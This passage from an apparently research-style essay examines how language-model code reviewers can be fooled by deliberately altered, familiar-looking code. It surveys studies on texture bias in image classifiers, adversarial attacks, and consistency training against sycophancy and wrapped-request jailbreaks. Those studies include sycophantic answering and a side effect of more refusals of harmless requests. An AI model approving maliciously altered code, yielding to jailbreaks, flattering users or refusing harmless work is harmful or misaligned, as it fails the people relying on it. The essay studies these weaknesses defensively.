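But a list of discoveries doesn't show how many flaws the model examined and missed. An old flaw wasn't necessarily hard to find, because few people may have looked at those lines. Some correct reports could also come from a low threshold for calling code unsafe, since *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* found that models systematically predict too many vulnerabilities.

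*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* compared its system's results with a set of confirmed bugs. When a language model made the final decision about a warning, the system missed some of those bugs with every model tested. The bugs were real mistakes by programmers and had not been selected for misleading language models.

An attacker makes exactly that selection. Let d(b) be the probability that a model detects a flaw b, let N be the mixture of flaws that programmers produce by accident, and let B be the set of flaws that an attacker could introduce. A bug-finding record is evidence about the average, while resistance to attack depends on the worst case:

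- Accidental flaws: E[d(b)], for b drawn from N.
- Chosen flaws: min d(b), over all b in B.

Suppose a model detects 99% of accidental flaws 95% of the time each, and the other 1% only 1% of the time. Its average detection rate is about 94%, but an attacker who can identify and reproduce the difficult kind faces a detection rate of 1%. A much longer record of accidental flaws would barely change the average and could still leave this weakness unnoticed.

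Missed flaws also matter less in bug finding than in reviewing contributions. A bug finder can scan thousands of functions, run the most promising cases and report only those it confirms, so it is useful even if it misses most flaws. A model that decides whether to accept a particular contribution has to judge that code, and finding a flaw elsewhere in the project doesn't make up for approving an altered function.

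## Bias-removal experiments outside code

Nobody appears to have trained a language model to overcome abstraction bias and then searched for new ways to mislead it. But researchers have run similar experiments on other biases, training image classifiers to rely less on texture and language models to ignore misleading remarks in a question. They also measured what else the training changed, which gives some idea of what to expect if developers try the same with code.

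### From texture to shape

A photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a classifier can label it correctly from either. To find out which one classifiers use, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which the two disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these to people and to classifiers, and measured shape bias as:

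shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture didn't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier at the time, scored 22.1% after ordinary training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Texture was enough for most of the image-classification task. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, included the right label in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Ordinary training therefore put little pressure on classifiers to learn shapes, much as ordinary code puts little pressure on a language model to check every letter in a vowel test.

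Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept each photograph's outline and label but replaced its texture with one unrelated to the label. The small-patch network reached only 10.0% accuracy on the repainted images, even after training on them, so the repainting had removed most of the useful texture. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

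The change lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, because texture is real evidence about what an object is. Training on repainted and ordinary photographs together raised accuracy to 74.6%. It also made the classifier more robust to noise, fog and other corruptions that were not in its training data. Its corruption error, a standard score for which lower is better, fell from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to the shape bias, since noise and bad weather disturb textures more than outlines.

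### Whether the shape bias caused the improvement

Repainting makes texture useless, but it also makes the training set much more varied, and either change could have made the classifier more robust. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects. They trained versions of a smaller network, ResNet18, on 20 ImageNet classes, using several kinds of modified image. One kind was the edge map, a line drawing that keeps the outlines and removes all texture. Every network also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on them.

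The table shows how each network answered on 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and its average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Modified images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
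| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles had made the networks more robust to corruption and that the shape bias was mostly a by-product. The network trained with edge maps gave more shape answers than the one trained with repainted photographs, so it should have resisted corruption better if shape bias were the cause. Instead, its accuracy on corrupted photographs was 15.6 points lower, and even below that of the network trained without modified images. The network trained with blended images had the best accuracy but gave relatively few shape answers.

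Edge maps look so unlike photographs that training on them may have done some harm, which could have hidden a small benefit from the shape bias. But the experiment shows that a stronger shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with code. If fine-tuning on altered patterns made a model better at finding vulnerabilities, the cause could be a weaker abstraction bias or more practice at tracing programs.

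Mummadi and colleagues also took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze its image filters, and adjusted only the numbers that scale and shift the filters' outputs. Adjusting these numbers on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blurred photographs from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on repainted images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network had evidently already learned useful features for both tasks but had given them little weight.

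That is encouraging for code, because a language model may likewise only need to make more use of its skill at tracing functions. However, the blur result comes from training on the same kind of blur used in the test, so it doesn't show that one small adjustment would help with every corruption.

### New attacks on the retrained classifiers

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that had the same architecture but different training. In addition to images with fog or camera noise, they tested the networks on images altered to fool each one specifically. The attack they used, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels in whatever direction increases the network's error, while keeping every change within a tiny limit. It is adaptive because it starts afresh for each network.

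Their collection included the networks that Geirhos and colleagues had trained, so a direct comparison is possible. The last row below shows the adversarially trained network that best withstood the attack. The test on repainted images used only 16 broad classes, so its scores look high compared with the others.

| Training | Ordinary images | Repainted images | Corrupted images | Images under attack |
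|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% | 18.4% |
| Repainted images only | 60.2% | 90.9% | 39.8% | 12.3% |
| Repainted and ordinary images | 74.6% | 91.0% | 46.9% | 22.5% |
| Repainted and ordinary, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 45.0% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 66.4% |

Training only on repainted images reversed the texture bias but made the network easier to attack. Its lower ordinary accuracy explains only part of this, since the ratio of accuracy under attack to ordinary accuracy also fell, from 24% to 20%. Mixed training raised accuracy under attack by about 4 points. Adversarial training raised it by 48 points, but the test used the same type of attack as the training, so this figure may not hold for other types.

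Adversarial training also increased shape bias, but more shape bias did not always mean more protection. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack was highest when shape bias was around 50% and fell when it was higher. Across all 48 networks, a stronger shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper concluded that no single bias they measured, including shape bias, could predict how well a network generalises.

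These results show that removing a bias and resisting attack are separate achievements. The Go experiments could not show this because the researchers always trained against the attack itself. A developer can remove a bias, confirm its removal with a good test, and still have a model that fails against a new search for inputs that fool it. A model can also resist attack while remaining biased, since the network that performed best under attack answered by texture about as often as by shape.

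The fourth row is relevant to how long such a change lasts. After the mixed training, Geirhos and colleagues fine-tuned the network on ordinary photographs for 60 passes through the data. It then had the best accuracy on ordinary photographs of the networks in the table, but it lost about 85% of its gains on repainted images and more than half of its gains on corrupted ones. The earlier calculation about altered functions suggested the same danger for code.

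All these networks are small by today's standards and classify photographs instead of reading text. Research on shape bias has continued, for instance in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026), but the older experiments are still useful because they tested bias, accuracy and attacks on the same networks.

### Answering as if the cue were absent

Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, is easier to isolate than the biases that let deceptive code mislead them. If a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds "I think the answer is B", a model becomes more likely to choose B and argue for it, usually without mentioning the user's remark.

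Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, reduced it in GPT-3.5-Turbo. They first asked the model a question without the remark and kept its response, including any reasoning. They then added the remark and fine-tuned the model to give the response it had given before. For a question x, a cue c and the model's own earlier response y, the loss is:

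L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x with c, earlier tokens of y)

The method needs no correct answers, because the model's own response to the plain question serves as the target. The consistency losses for code similarly compare two versions of a program. The user's remark suggested a randomly chosen option, which was sometimes correct. If the suggestions had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggested, which would be a new bias.

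To measure the effect, Chua and colleagues always suggested a wrong answer and calculated:

biased reasoning rate = share choosing that answer with the cue − share choosing it without the cue

They tested the trained model on new sets of questions, with the cue used in training and with eight other biases. As a control, they fine-tuned a second model on its own responses to plain questions. Two of the biases have no single wrong answer to count, so their rate is how often the model changed its answer.

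| Source of bias | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square beside one option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
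| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained biases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The trained bias fell by 86% and the untrained ones by 37% on average. The control reduced the untrained biases by 12%, so about a third of the 37% reduction didn't depend on training with cues. The rest shows that the effect spread to biases that the training data did not include. For example, the influence of a black square beside an option fell by more than half, although that cue has little in common with a user's opinion.

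Chua and colleagues trained with 64 paraphrases of the user's remark, placed at different points in the prompt. With only one wording, biases that the training didn't target fell by 20% instead of 37%. This suggests that training on altered code patterns should include many kinds of edit. The evidence is indirect, however, because the paraphrases all give the same cue, whereas a missing letter and a reversed comparison require different checks.

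The training barely helped when the model had to read an argument for a wrong answer, and it did no better than the control when the bias came from the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model may copy faulty steps from the argument, and that reordering the options adds no misleading text to ignore. The model also didn't become more consistent when the researchers paraphrased the question. It had apparently learned to ignore a range of distracting additions, but not to reason in the same way about every version of a question.

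### Consistency training against sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied the same method to newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They used it against sycophancy and, separately, against jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in other text. For the jailbreaks, they trained the model to refuse the wrapped request as it had refused the plain one.

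They also tried a variant that works on activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer while it processes text. If h is the activation at layer l and token t, the variant minimises:

L = average over t and l of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(prompt without cue)‖²

Here h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The average covers only the tokens shared by the ends of both prompts, since the added text has no counterpart in the plain prompt. This loss trains the model to process the two prompts similarly, while the original method trains it only to give the same response.

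The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. The first two rows come from models trained against sycophancy and the others from models trained against jailbreaks. XSTest and the chosen part of WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful.

| Measure | Before training | Training on responses | Training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
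| Accuracy without a suggestion | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Gemini had little sycophancy to remove. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, improved more, from 67.8% to 79.5% when trained on responses and to 80.1% when trained on activations. Its accuracy on plain questions also rose slightly with both methods.

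Training on responses had a much larger effect against jailbreaks, but the model also refused more harmless requests. It did become better at telling jailbreaks from harmless requests, since the gap between harmless requests answered and jailbreaks answered grew from about 36 points to 70, averaged over the two tests of each kind. A general reluctance to answer could therefore explain only part of these changes. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals, but they did not try this.

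The jailbreaks in these tests came from fixed collections and included some kinds that had appeared in training and others that had not. Irpan and colleagues do not report searching for new jailbreaks against the trained models, so the 2.9% success rate applies only to known attacks.

The two methods also changed the models in different ways, so a lower bias score doesn't show what a model has learned to do instead. In a smaller Gemma model, both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, but training on responses moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and training on activations hardly lowered the loss on responses.

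### Why familiar code is a harder case

In Chua and colleagues' training data, the user's suggestions were random. With four options, each one had a one-in-four chance of being right, no better than guessing, so a model loses nothing by ignoring them. By comparison, a familiar function's usual behaviour is an excellent guide to what the code does.

Consistency training lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might also learn to ignore too much, and that attention to detail may have declined more than their tests could show. That would be a minor defect in a model that answers general questions, but a model that overlooks details when reading code has the problem the training was meant to solve.

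Consistency training also needs a version of the input without the cue. A developer can delete a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", but the cue in the nine-letter vowel test is the familiar function itself, which can't be deleted. Chua and colleagues had the same problem with the order of answer options, since options always have some order. The ten-letter test can't serve as the clean version because its answer for 'u' is different.

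A developer could avoid this problem by rewriting the altered function in an unfamiliar form. The nine-letter test might become nine separate comparisons, which give the same result but look less like the idiom. If the model answers correctly for that version, its answer could be the training target for the original function. For a short function, though, running the code provides a more reliable target with less effort. The method would be most useful for explanations, or for code that is difficult to run.

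Texture is more like familiar code, because it is part of the image and usually indicates the right label. Repainting the images removed that connection, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 16 points. An equivalent training set for code would contain functions whose familiar form had no relation to their output. A model trained only on such data might stop using what it knows about common functions. Mixing in ordinary code should preserve more of that knowledge, as it did for images.

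An image classifier that ignores texture has to lose some accuracy, because an outline may be too blurred to identify an animal that could be identified by its fur. Code has an advantage because the lines of a self-contained function always determine what it returns for a given input. A model that could trace every line perfectly could therefore ignore the function's familiar form without predicting outputs less accurately. Real models, however, make mistakes in long traces and often see calls to functions defined elsewhere. Knowing what such functions usually do helps fill the gaps.

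Reviewing code requires knowledge of familiar patterns, even when the model traces the code perfectly. A model with no memory of the normal vowel test could work out that the nine-letter version returns False for 'u', but it would have no basis for reporting the missing letter as a mistake, because it could not compare that result with what the function should return. Training a model simply to ignore familiar patterns could therefore improve its predictions of what code returns but make it worse at reviewing code.
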